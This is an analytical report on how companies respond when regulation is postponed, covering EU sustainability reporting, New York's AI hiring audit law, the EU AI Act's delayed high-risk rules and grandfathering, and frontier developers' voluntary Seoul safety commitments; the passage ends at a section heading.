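The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions, following detailed European standards. The largest listed companies went first. A directive known as "stop the clock", in force since 17 April 2025, postponed the duty for companies due to report in 2026 and 2027, according to a legal note on Mondaq. A second proposal in the same package, the Omnibus, would exempt many smaller companies entirely. Companies had to decide how to respond to the delay while the exemption was still being negotiated.

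In April 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025) asked its own teams what their clients were doing. It reported that 88% were not stopping their projects, a figure that combines the 58% that were continuing, the 22% that had paused and the 8% that were undecided. The other 12% had stopped. Of the 23 clients that the Omnibus would exempt, about 15 (two thirds) planned to keep reporting voluntarily.

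Both the sample and the source are biased towards activity, because the clients were already paying KPMG for this work and the people answering earn their living from it. One reason for continuing also applies only to EU directives, which each country has to write into its own law. KPMG lists the risk that some countries would not adopt the postponement in time, leaving companies with subsidiaries there bound by the old date. France adopted it on 30 April.

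PwC (2025) ran a larger survey than KPMG's, covering 496 companies, but included only those that already reported under the European or international standards or planned to. Among those planning a first CSRD report, about 40% intended to use the two extra years, and about 40% intended to keep to the original timetable even if the law no longer required it. More than half of all respondents felt growing pressure to report, from inside and outside the company (ESG Today, *Most Companies Say Pressure for Sustainability Reporting Increasing Despite Regulatory Pullback*).

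These are all statements of intent. A company may tell a consultant that it is staying on schedule and still publish a much thinner report. Even so, the 40% share planning to comply voluntarily is far above the 7% of small American companies that paid for an auditor's check. One reason may be that customers and lenders were asking many of the European companies for the data. Another may be that companies can plan to comply without spending anything, while the GAO counted companies that had already paid.

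The exemption came in December 2025, when the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Exempt companies that had paused in April saved money, while those that had carried on had paid for a report that was no longer legally required. Some of their customers may still want it.

### What happened to those who waited

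| Postponed duty | Did companies believe the new date? | Did early movers lose money? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 codes | Over half of respondents feared another delay | Probably some, on a second year of training | Everyone switched on the new date |
| Auditor's check | Few small companies acted as if they did | Yes, in fees, though their shares held up better | Permanent exemption, later widened |
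| Car exhaust limits | Carmakers pressed for more time and got it | No clear sign of it | Two limits arrived late and Congress loosened the third |
| Sustainability reports | PwC's respondents split evenly on using the delay | Yes, if the law later exempted them and nobody else wanted the report | Exemption for smaller companies |

Companies that doubted a compliance date were right more often than not. By October 2009 the SEC had moved the date for small American companies five times, so they had little reason to believe its sixth announcement. The theory that waiting has value when a rule may disappear fits these companies. It also fits the providers who held off on ICD-10 because they feared another delay, although that delay never came.

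ICD-10 probably survived because insurers and hospitals have to use the same codes, so Congress could hardly exempt small practices while everyone else switched. Insurers and software companies also had a reason to defend the date, because they had spent money that they would recover only once everybody moved. Companies had no similar reason to defend the auditor's check, since a large company gains little when a small one hires an auditor. The investors who might have gained were scattered.

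Two of the four postponements ended in exemption and a third in a weaker limit, but this doesn't show that delay leads to exemption. Delay could plausibly contribute, since every extension gives opponents more time and leaves more companies unprepared. However, the same complaints about cost could have caused both the delay and the exemption, in which case repeal might have been just as likely if the rule had started on time. The cases are also a biased sample. Few people write about a rule that is postponed once and then quietly followed, so four well-documented postponements can't show how often a delay ends in exemption.

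A company's size is a better guide to whether it will be exempted from a postponed rule than the number of delays is. Both exemptions went to smaller companies. Large American companies have had to accept the auditor's check since 2004, and the largest European companies are still bound by the reporting rules, so a large company that stopped work in the hope of repeal would have been wrong both times. If the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI follow the same course, a small seller of hiring software has better reason to wait than a bank does.

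## Do AI rules change what ordinary companies say, plan and spend?

AI rules have so far changed what ordinary companies write and plan more clearly than what they do. Ordinary companies here means the banks, retailers, employers and small developers that build or use AI, not the few laboratories that train the most capable models. Almost nobody has inspected what these companies do with AI, so researchers have relied on annual reports, an experiment on managers, interviews with staff and counts of published documents.

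### What companies tell investors

The largest body of evidence is the annual reports that US listed companies file with the SEC. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of them, from over 7,000 companies, and found the increase in AI-risk mentions described earlier, from 4% to 43% in four years. They checked 385 keyword matches by hand and only two weren't about AI, so the rise itself is not in doubt.

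Regulation does little to explain when companies began mentioning AI more often in their annual reports. Listed companies already had to describe their most significant risks in 2020, and that duty didn't change. The share of reports that mentioned AI, as a risk or otherwise, rose from 19% for 2022 to 35% for 2023 and 51% for 2024. About half of that growth came before the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, since most companies had already filed their 2023 reports. Some companies may have been reacting to the draft Act, but the timing again suggests that ChatGPT prompted the growth.

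The SEC has probably also had some effect on what companies disclose about AI. It has repeatedly warned them against "AI-washing", or making exaggerated claims about their AI, and has asked for company-specific risk disclosures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to earlier research on cybersecurity, which found that companies wrote more about the risk after the SEC issued guidance, though researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

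The SEC has rarely backed its warnings about AI with court action. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counts 23 AI-related cases the SEC has brought in federal court since 2000, most of them over promotional schemes or share offerings that never happened. Three involved public companies, all small. Shareholders have also sued companies for saying too little about AI risks, and company lawyers may worry more about those lawsuits.

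Adding a warning is an easy precaution against such a lawsuit. In 2024, 26% of all companies, or 60% of those that mentioned AI as a risk, mentioned it in the risk section of their report but not in the section that describes their business. Banks and property companies were among those that often warned about AI but seldom described it as part of their operations. Some of these warnings are sensible, since a bank that uses no AI can still lose money to criminals who do. But companies averaged only 2.7 sentences each on AI risk, which leaves little room to explain what they are doing about it.

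### What managers plan

A better way to isolate the effect of a rule is to tell some managers about it and not others. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. The same four researchers gave the details in an earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

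They launched an online survey in August 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and kept the answers of 1,245 managers at US companies with at least 50 employees. The companies were in healthcare, retail and transport. The researchers divided the managers at random into five groups of about 250. One group read that businesses would have to think about biased data, safety, privacy and how to explain an algorithm's decisions. The other four read about a source of regulation:

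- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law on AI in general
- the federal agency that oversees the manager's own industry
- existing law, such as negligence and employment discrimination
- California's new privacy law

Because the first group also read about ethical problems, any difference between the groups should come from the mention of regulation.

All four texts about regulation made managers rate safety as more important, and none made them care more about layoffs. The texts also reduced managers' plans to use AI. On average, managers expected to use it in 3.4 business processes over the following year, and reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act cut that by 0.55, or 16%. The text about industry agencies had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. That comparison is harder to interpret because transport managers read that their regulator wanted to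 remove barriers to self-driving cars.

The text about existing law cut planned AI use at least as much as the text about the proposed Act, although it described no new duty or penalty. This fits the attention view if the fine managers expected stayed the same. But some managers may have learned for the first time that they could be sued over AI, which would have changed that expectation.

Regulation had no clear effect on how much managers planned to spend on AI, but it changed how they divided the money. They gave about 15% to developing an AI strategy, and three of the four texts about regulation raised that share by two to three percentage points, mostly by reducing the shares for staff training and bought-in software. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, managers also planned to hire more managers,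 but no more of any other kind of worker.

It is unclear how much of the extra money would go to AI risk. The survey described the category as developing an AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy, which could mean a safety review or a sales plan. The experiment also didn't test the effect of delays. Most of the texts about new rules gave 2020 as the starting year, and the researchers deliberately kept that date fixed.

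The answers came from a survey that took about seven minutes, and the researchers stress that they measured intentions. An experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave some German tax advisers information about how far AI could automate their work, then linked the survey answers to their firms' job advertisements over the following months. The information changed the advisers' plans to adopt AI but had no visible effect on their hiring. The experiment concerned automation, not regulation, so it can't show that the American managers would have failed to follow through, but it does make their stated plans weaker evidence of what their companies went on to do.

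### Who gets the staff and the money

Upcoming regulation seems to be most useful to people in companies who already want to work on AI risk. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside resources, even before anyone enforces the rules. Citing regulation in a request for money works best in companies that already have a legal or compliance department.

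The ranking of concerns suggests the same thing. Four of the studies asked practitioners to compare issues such as privacy, fairness and transparency, and privacy came first every time. Deng and colleagues link this to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the oldest and best-known rules that apply to this work. But customers also care a great deal about privacy, so the law may not be the main reason.

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put other AI development ahead of this work. Companies assign engineers to the product first. Staff who check for bias have to fit into the product team's schedule, which often leaves time for only a superficial test, and managers resist checks that would delay a launch. Existing specialist roles are often insecure. Start-ups have the most trouble, because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

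This can be true even though AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025 in the survey mentioned earlier, because product teams may have grown faster. Suppose a company goes from 10 governance staff and 100 developers to 12 and 150. It has 20% more governance staff, but each now has 12.5 developers to keep up with instead of 10.

The three-quarters figure is a count of studies, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and people in almost any department will tell an interviewer that they need more staff. The evidence that rules bring in resources has the same weakness, because it comes from staff recalling arguments they won, not from budgets before and after a law. Most of the studies also cover older kinds of AI rather than the generative models that companies have adopted since 2022.

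Even if the money arrives, it may pay for symbolic compliance. Practitioners in several of the studies feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking because they had no time to do them properly. Deng and colleagues compare this with research on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague, so companies set up personnel procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct even where practice had not changed. They think something similar may already be happening with AI.

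There are also signs of more substantial change. Before 2023, developers in these studies mostly tested for unfair outcomes after a scandal or because one colleague insisted. In later studies, many had a regular procedure for testing, and some companies now assess staff partly on the quality of their documentation. On the attention view, routines like these should survive a delay. However, few of the studies followed the same people over time.

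### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether an AI rule changes conduct, because it requires employers to publish a document that anyone should be able to find. An employer that uses software to score or rank applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. American regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law lets employers keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.7 as long as they publish the figure.

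New York's city council passed its law on AI in hiring in November 2021, and the law took effect on 1 January 2023 (JD Supra). The city delayed enforcement while it wrote the detailed rules. In February 2023, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues still gave 15 April as the start of enforcement in *Local Law 144*. The city published the final rules in April and began enforcement on 5 July (Mondaq, *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*).

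About five months later, researchers had 155 students look for the audits as job applicants would. The students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Nobody had counted audits before the postponement, so the figures can't show whether the extra months helped employers prepare.

The 95% of employers that published no audit didn't necessarily all break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and two companies can use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be about 9% if half of the 391 employers used covered software, and 90% if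 only 20 did. The study's term for this is "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Employers also have reason to keep a poor audit result private, because it could help an applicant sue for discrimination under federal law, where the damages can be far larger than the city's fines. Nearly all the audits that the students found had ratios above 0.8. Either the software was mostly fair by this measure or employers with worse results did not publish them, and the public documents don't show which.

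The fines are high enough to deter companies if the city imposes them. They run from $500 to $1,500 a day per violation, so one violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, then under the deterrence formula a company would do better to buy one once the yearly chance of the maximum fine passed about 4%. But the city relied on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

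The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither the software nor an audit. Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, but the result shows that inspectors can find possible violations that a complaints system misses.

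The city has since promised to improve. By November 2026 its consumer agency had a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and had made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Researchers could now run a better study by checking the same 391 employers again. If they found many more audits, stronger enforcement would be a likely cause, since the law's text would not have changed. They would still have to allow for employers that had started using such software in the meantime.

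In Illinois, by contrast, civil rights law has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on applicants or staff, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A published audit alone doesn't satisfy the rule, but someone still has to prove the discriminatory effect.

### The AI Act on Hugging Face

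Developers outside the large laboratories often publish their work on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications. Each item can have a descriptive page, where developers could show how they comply with the AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected about 4.2 million of these pages in September 2026, the month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They found relevant mentions of the Act on 1,394 pages, or about one in 3,000.

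In 1,128 of the 1,394, the mention was a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared that their model complied. Others told users in the EU that the Act applied to them, which passes the responsibility on to them. Few explained how they had met any particular duty, so a reader can't check the claim. These statements resemble the privacy policies that German companies rewrote for the GDPR, though most of those policies contained more of the required information.

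The figure of one in 3,000 overstates the neglect. Many of the pages describe hobby projects or narrow tools to which the Act's duties don't apply, and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules. Companies may also handle compliance outside the platform. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore don't treat a page's silence as a breach, for much the same reason as the researchers in New York.

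Dataset and model pages also often lack the information the Act requires for high-risk systems, whether or not they name the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset pages, in which 3.5% described where the data came from and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. Another study scored 100 model pages and found that they usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information. Most of these datasets and models don't have to meet the high-risk requirements, so the studies don't show how many developers are breaking the law.

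Hugging Face users have done little to enforce the Act. Of 41 relevant discussions on the site, 15 alleged a violation, and one user started ten of those. Other users reported that person for spam in three of those ten. American workers could use news of a safety fine to press their employers for improvements, but the people a model affects are rarely on Hugging Face and may not know which model a company has used.

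### Giving up the tool

A company can also respond to a rule by not using the AI, which leaves no audit or statement to count. The American managers in the 2019 experiment said they would adopt less AI, and the drop was larger at companies with less than $10 million in revenue. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided hiring software because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, wrote on Hugging Face that they had retired the models partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements. They also wanted to tidy up their range of models, so the Act may only have sped up a decision they would have made anyway.

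These are a few cases, and nobody knows how many companies have done the same, but they are some of the clearest examples of an AI rule changing what a company does. They probably come mostly from companies that gained little from the software, since a large employer with a million applications a year can't easily go back to reading them by hand. An employer that has only stopped using the software can also start again once it decides the law is harmless, much as websites brought back their vendors after the GDPR.

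New York requires audits of software but not of human recruiters, so when an employer switches back to them, applicants learn less about possible bias than before. The switch reduces discrimination only if the recruiters are fairer than the software they replace, and none of these studies compared the two.

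## What have companies done since AI deadlines were postponed?

No company has yet had to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the EU postponed them six days before the first were due to apply. Surveys from before and after the postponement suggest that companies kept preparing at about the same slow pace. But the amending law has been in force for only four months, and no published data seem to follow the same companies through the change.

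### How the dates moved

The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, as part of a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. By early April 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had backed the delay, and on 7 May their negotiators agreed on a text. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

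| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
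| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement covers both the companies that supply high-risk systems ("providers" in the Act) and the companies that use them ("deployers"). Legislators also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

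For eight months, companies had a legal deadline of August 2026 and a probable one of December 2027. A company that needed six months to prepare had to decide in early February whether to begin. Suppose waiting would save it €240,000, the value calculated earlier for spending €2 million 16 months later, and being unprepared in August would cost it €1 million on average if the delay failed. Waiting would then save money on average only if the delay was at least 81% likely. In a member state with no authority to impose a fine, being unprepared might cost only €100,000, and the delay would need to be only about 29% likely. Many companies could therefore have sensibly stopped work months before the law changed.

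### The case for delay

The Act describes what a high-risk system must achieve, such as adequate accuracy, and leaves the detail to technical standards. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), said the standards are meant to give companies a clear list of how to comply. The standards weren't ready, and legislators warned in the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

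One such cost is wasted work. For example, a seller of hiring software might spend €2 million in 2026 complying with its own reading of the Act, then have to redo a third of the work because of standards published a year later. Complying early would have cost it about €670,000 more than waiting.

DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby group, argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and national authorities. It had a motive to exaggerate because its members would have had to pay for compliance, but it was right that many authorities were missing. Eight of the 27 member states had announced their AI regulators by August 2025, according to Littler's *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025). Callahan's *EU’s AI Act ‘Teeth Pulled’ by Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that nine had fully designated theirs by June 2026.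 Announcing a regulator and fully designating one are different steps, so comparing the two counts doesn't measure progress. Callahan's article also appears to be machine-written, so it is a weak source for an exact number.

The argument about standards is stronger for providers than for deployers, because the standards mostly tell providers how to build and test a system. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool has simpler duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell employees about it, according to the law firm Kinstellar's *AI In HR* (2026). Most employers could have started on these duties without a technical standard, yet legislators gave them the same 16 months as providers.

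The delay also may not solve the problem that prompted it. Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) warned in May that the standards might still be late in 2027. The Commission can issue its own technical specifications instead, but it had published no detailed timetable for this. According to Legal 500, as of 20 November 2026 the Commission still hadn't finalised its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, involving a person in the decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the category. Nor does a clause in the terms of use ruling out high-risk uses, if the marketing promotes them. A company relying on either can't yet be sure whether its system is high-risk.

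### The case against delay

The main objection to the delay is that people will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that biased AI could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The Act's safeguards might not have prevented every such case in their first year, especially with so few authorities in place, so people lost less protection than the length of the delay suggests.

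Other laws still apply to many of the same systems. National Law Review's *Global AI and Data Compliance* gives the example of France, where employers must consult their works council before introducing AI that affects working conditions. A Paris appeal court confirmed in May 2026 that judges can suspend a tool introduced without that consultation, even during a pilot. France's privacy regulator requires a data protection assessment for AI used in recruitment and has announced enforcement on such tools for 2026. French employers therefore have less room to delay than employers in countries without such rules.

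Critics also object to how the Commission reached its position. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-profit organisations. These figures don't show that the complaint about missing standards was wrong. Others think legislators changed too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

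### Two hiring tools, two months apart

The longest-lasting effect of the delay may come from the grandfathering rule in Article 111 of the AI Act, which exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Postponing the duties also postponed the cut-off for this exemption.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows a larger change for regulated products. Legislators postponed the duties for these products by one year and the cut-off by two. The old cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, although the duties for products began a year later. A medical device launched in January 2027 would therefore probably have had to comply from August 2027. The cut-off is now the date on which the duties begin, which for medical devices is August 2028.

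The exemption also applies to a type and model of system based on when its first unit was sold, so it covers copies sold much later. Suppose one company launches Tool A, which ranks job applicants, on 15 November 2027, and a competitor launches Tool B, which does the same, on 15 January 2028.

The maker of Tool B must manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and show that the tool meets the requirements before selling it. Employers that use Tool B must oversee it, keep the logs and tell their staff. The maker of Tool A and its customers have none of these duties, though discrimination and privacy law cover both tools. The company could sell Tool A to a new customer in 2031 without either of them taking on these duties, as long as it hadn't significantly changed the design. An employer choosing between the tools might prefer Tool A because it involves less work.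 If Tool A were intended for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption is worth more the longer the maker can leave the product unchanged. With the costs used earlier, €2 million to comply and €300,000 a year to stay compliant, the maker of Tool A saves €3.5 million if it sells the tool unchanged for five years. If it has to redesign the tool after one year, it saves €300,000 in running costs and about €180,000 by paying the €2 million a year later. So the incentive to launch early is strongest for products that rarely change, such as a simple credit-scoring formula. It is weaker for tools built on language models if replacing the model counts as a significant change, because developers replace models often. The rule also gives the maker of Tool A a reason to avoid a redesign that would make the tool fairer.

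Critics expect a rush to market late in 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gives companies an incentive to launch the riskiest systems first, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar prediction. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave hiring software as an example of a system that could escape the obligations indefinitely. Their reasoning fits deterrence theory, but they spoke in April 2026 and cited no company already doing this.

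Sales data from 2026 can't show whether companies will rush to launch tools while the exemption is available. A tool launched this year gets the same exemption as one launched in November 2027, so companies have no reason to hurry yet. Any rush should appear in autumn 2027. Researchers could look for it by comparing launches of hiring and credit software with launches of business software outside the high-risk list.

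### Preparation before the delay

Surveys from before the delay found many companies unprepared, although nearly all of these surveys come from firms that sell compliance advice. In September 2024, according to Callahan, Deloitte's German legal arm surveyed 500 people who make decisions about AI. It found that 53.8% of their organisations had taken no steps to comply with the AI Act and 26.2% had started. The deadline was then 23 months away, so a company that needed a year to prepare had no reason to begin yet.

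In the Irish law firm Arthur Cox's *AI Survey 2025* (2025), a quarter of respondents didn't know whether they were providers or deployers under the EU AI Act, although providers have much heavier duties. While 28% were developing AI tools in-house, only 14% expected the Act to affect them strongly. Some of the in-house developers may have been right not to expect a strong effect, since most in-house tools are not high-risk.

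Littler, a law firm that represents employers, provides the best baseline because it has asked about the AI Act every year since 2024. Its 2025 survey covered more than 400 in-house lawyers, human resources staff and executives across Europe. Only 18% called their organisation very prepared, though the share was 28% among large companies. Another 20% said theirs wasn't prepared at all, the same share as in 2024, so employers felt hardly more ready even though the deadline was a year closer.

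Littler asked the other 80% of respondents what they had done. Reviewing or updating policies on AI use was again the most common step, taken by about half of them, while 34% had audited their use of AI and 29% had made someone responsible for compliance. If the unprepared fifth had done none of this, the shares of all respondents were about 41%, 27% and 23%.

### Preparation after the delay

Littler (2026) repeated the survey in August and September 2026, within about two months of the delay becoming law, and received nearly 500 responses. Of the employers that responded, 93% had taken at least one step to prepare for the Act, but no single step had been taken by a majority. About a quarter had made someone responsible for compliance, according to the firm's press release, *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026).

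That quarter is a small rise from 23% in 2025 if it refers to all respondents, or a small fall from 29% if it refers only to those who felt at least somewhat prepared. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, so neither comparison shows a real change. Littler earns money when employers worry about the law, but it had the same motive in both years, so the comparison between years is more reliable than either year's figure.

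Under the original timetable, employers would have been close to the deadline in the summer of 2026. Websites made most of their GDPR cuts in the last few days before that law's deadline, but Littler's figures show no sign of a similar rush to name someone responsible for the AI Act. Employers may have seen the delay coming and held back, or they might have ignored the original deadline too, as most of the New York employers may have done with the audit law. The survey can't show which, because Littler didn't ask employers what they would have done without the delay.

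Employers kept paying attention to AI rules. The share expecting regulatory changes on AI to affect how they manage staff rose from 58% to 67%, even though the most demanding rules had just been postponed. Their use of AI didn't slow either. In 2026, 94% used it for some human resources or employment law work, though much of that use, such as drafting documents, wouldn't count as high-risk. The share that had cut jobs because of AI rose from 13% to 28%.

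The compliance company Ethisphere (2026) surveyed 134 organisations, mostly large multinationals, in June and July 2026, after the political agreement. The survey covered only AI use within their ethics and compliance teams. Of these teams, 85% had a written AI policy and 78% had a list of approved tools, but only 32% monitored or audited how people used the tools, and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Eleven percent felt very prepared to answer questions from a regulator, auditor or board member about their AI use.

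Ethisphere also reports that only 2% named regulatory uncertainty as what was holding back responsible use of AI, and concludes that these teams aren't waiting for the EU. That doesn't follow, because the question was about what limited their adoption of AI. Most respondents named errors or leaks of confidential data, and a team could give that answer and still have shelved its work on the Act when the deadline was postponed.

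### What companies and their advisers say

Most public statements about the delay come from people with something to sell. Guru Sethupathy of Optro, which sells compliance software, told TechTarget that companies shouldn't treat the delay as an "excuse to wait". In TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an executive at SambaNova, which sells AI hardware, argues that European banks and hospitals are already running AI responsibly, ahead of the law. He gives no figures, and the article also recommends AI hardware that fits into existing data centres.

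Deloitte called further delays "highly unlikely" and advised companies to use the time to build up their governance. Legal 500 advised them not to plan on another extension, because legislators had set fixed dates that didn't depend on when standards were published. The text of the law supports this advice. However, American regulators gave small companies a similar assurance about the auditor's check in 2009, and Congress exempted them the next year. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for more time. Companies could reasonably see some chance of another delay.

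No company seems to have said publicly that it stopped preparing. A company would gain little by announcing this and might alarm customers, so the lack of announcements isn't evidence that companies have kept preparing.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, covering decisions such as hiring and lending. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. In October 2026 National Law Review listed Colorado among the places whose laws on AI in employment were "active or taking effect through 2027". It is unclear from that description which duties Colorado employers already had to meet.

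There appear to be no published figures on how the postponement affected companies in Colorado. National surveys can't isolate its effect because they cover employers across the country. Littler's (2026) survey of US employers found that 68% had a formal policy on AI at work, up from 38% a year earlier. Another 13% had only guidelines in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect employers turning guidelines into policies. Only 55% had a formal process for reviewing or approving AI tools. Because policies spread quickly while Colorado was delaying its law, a rise among Colorado employers would be little evidence of the delay's effect unless it were smaller than the rise in similar states.

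### The evidence still missing

National authorities can't yet report on compliance with the high-risk rules, since companies don't have to follow them until December 2027. After that, inspectors could use companies' dated test records to find out which companies had paused. They would learn less from the makers of exempt products, which needn't keep such records.

Job advertisements could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could count the AI compliance staff that companies sought and compare the two groups from the earlier example of AI testers, those with postponed duties and those without. If the delay led companies to pause, the gap between the groups should have widened after November 2025. Advertisements would miss staff moved between projects within a company and wouldn't show what the new staff did.

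Surveys are the cheapest option. Deterrence theory predicts that a company needing 12 months to prepare will have started at the beginning of December 2026, while the attention view predicts a later start. Littler's survey from August and September 2026 came too early to distinguish these patterns. A survey in the spring of 2027 could distinguish them if it asked the same companies when they stopped preparing, when they restarted and who made the decision.

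## Did frontier developers keep the safety commitments they made voluntarily?

Most frontier developers published the safety frameworks they had promised, but their revisions loosened far more existing commitments than they tightened. The developers made the promise in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but no regulator could enforce the promise.

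### The pledge in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Seoul Summit*) and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't mitigate its risks (Total Telecom, *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*). By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added more companies to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

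Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve published safety frameworks, with their dates. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks from 2023, and Google DeepMind had released its first four days before the pledge. South Korea's Naver followed in June 2024, and Magic, a start-up that was not among the original sixteen, in July. No others appeared until February 2025, when Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere published theirs between the 3rd and the 11th. The chip maker Nvidia, also not among the sixteen, was six days late.

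xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the date only with a draft, and published a final version in August 2025. Six of the sixteen signatories are missing from Zhu's collection, which runs to the summer of 2026: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Some of them may have concluded that they weren't training models near the frontier and had little to publish.

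The rush in early February looks much like the one among websites in the last days before the GDPR took effect, although nobody could fine an AI company for missing the date. The attention view explains this better than deterrence does. A summit with ministers and journalists drew each company's attention to the document and set a date for it, and a company that arrived without one risked awkward questions. The six absent companies apparently faced no consequences that mattered to them.

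### How much the frameworks promised

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework and still commit itself to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

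Companies did particularly badly on stating how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25%, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" to leave decisions on important steps, such as pausing development, for later. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether the company followed it or whether it would work, so an 18% score doesn't mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. They work at SaferAI, which had proposed the ideal framework behind the criteria, and another group might weight the criteria differently. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

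Their "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, answers part of that objection. If one company scored 50% on audits and nothing on testing, and another did the reverse, each would average 25%, but the ceiling would be 50%. The actual ceiling was 54%, three times the median, so developers could have promised much more by copying one another. The gap was widest for governance, such as who may veto a release, where companies don't have to wait for new science.

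### Tracing 710 commitments

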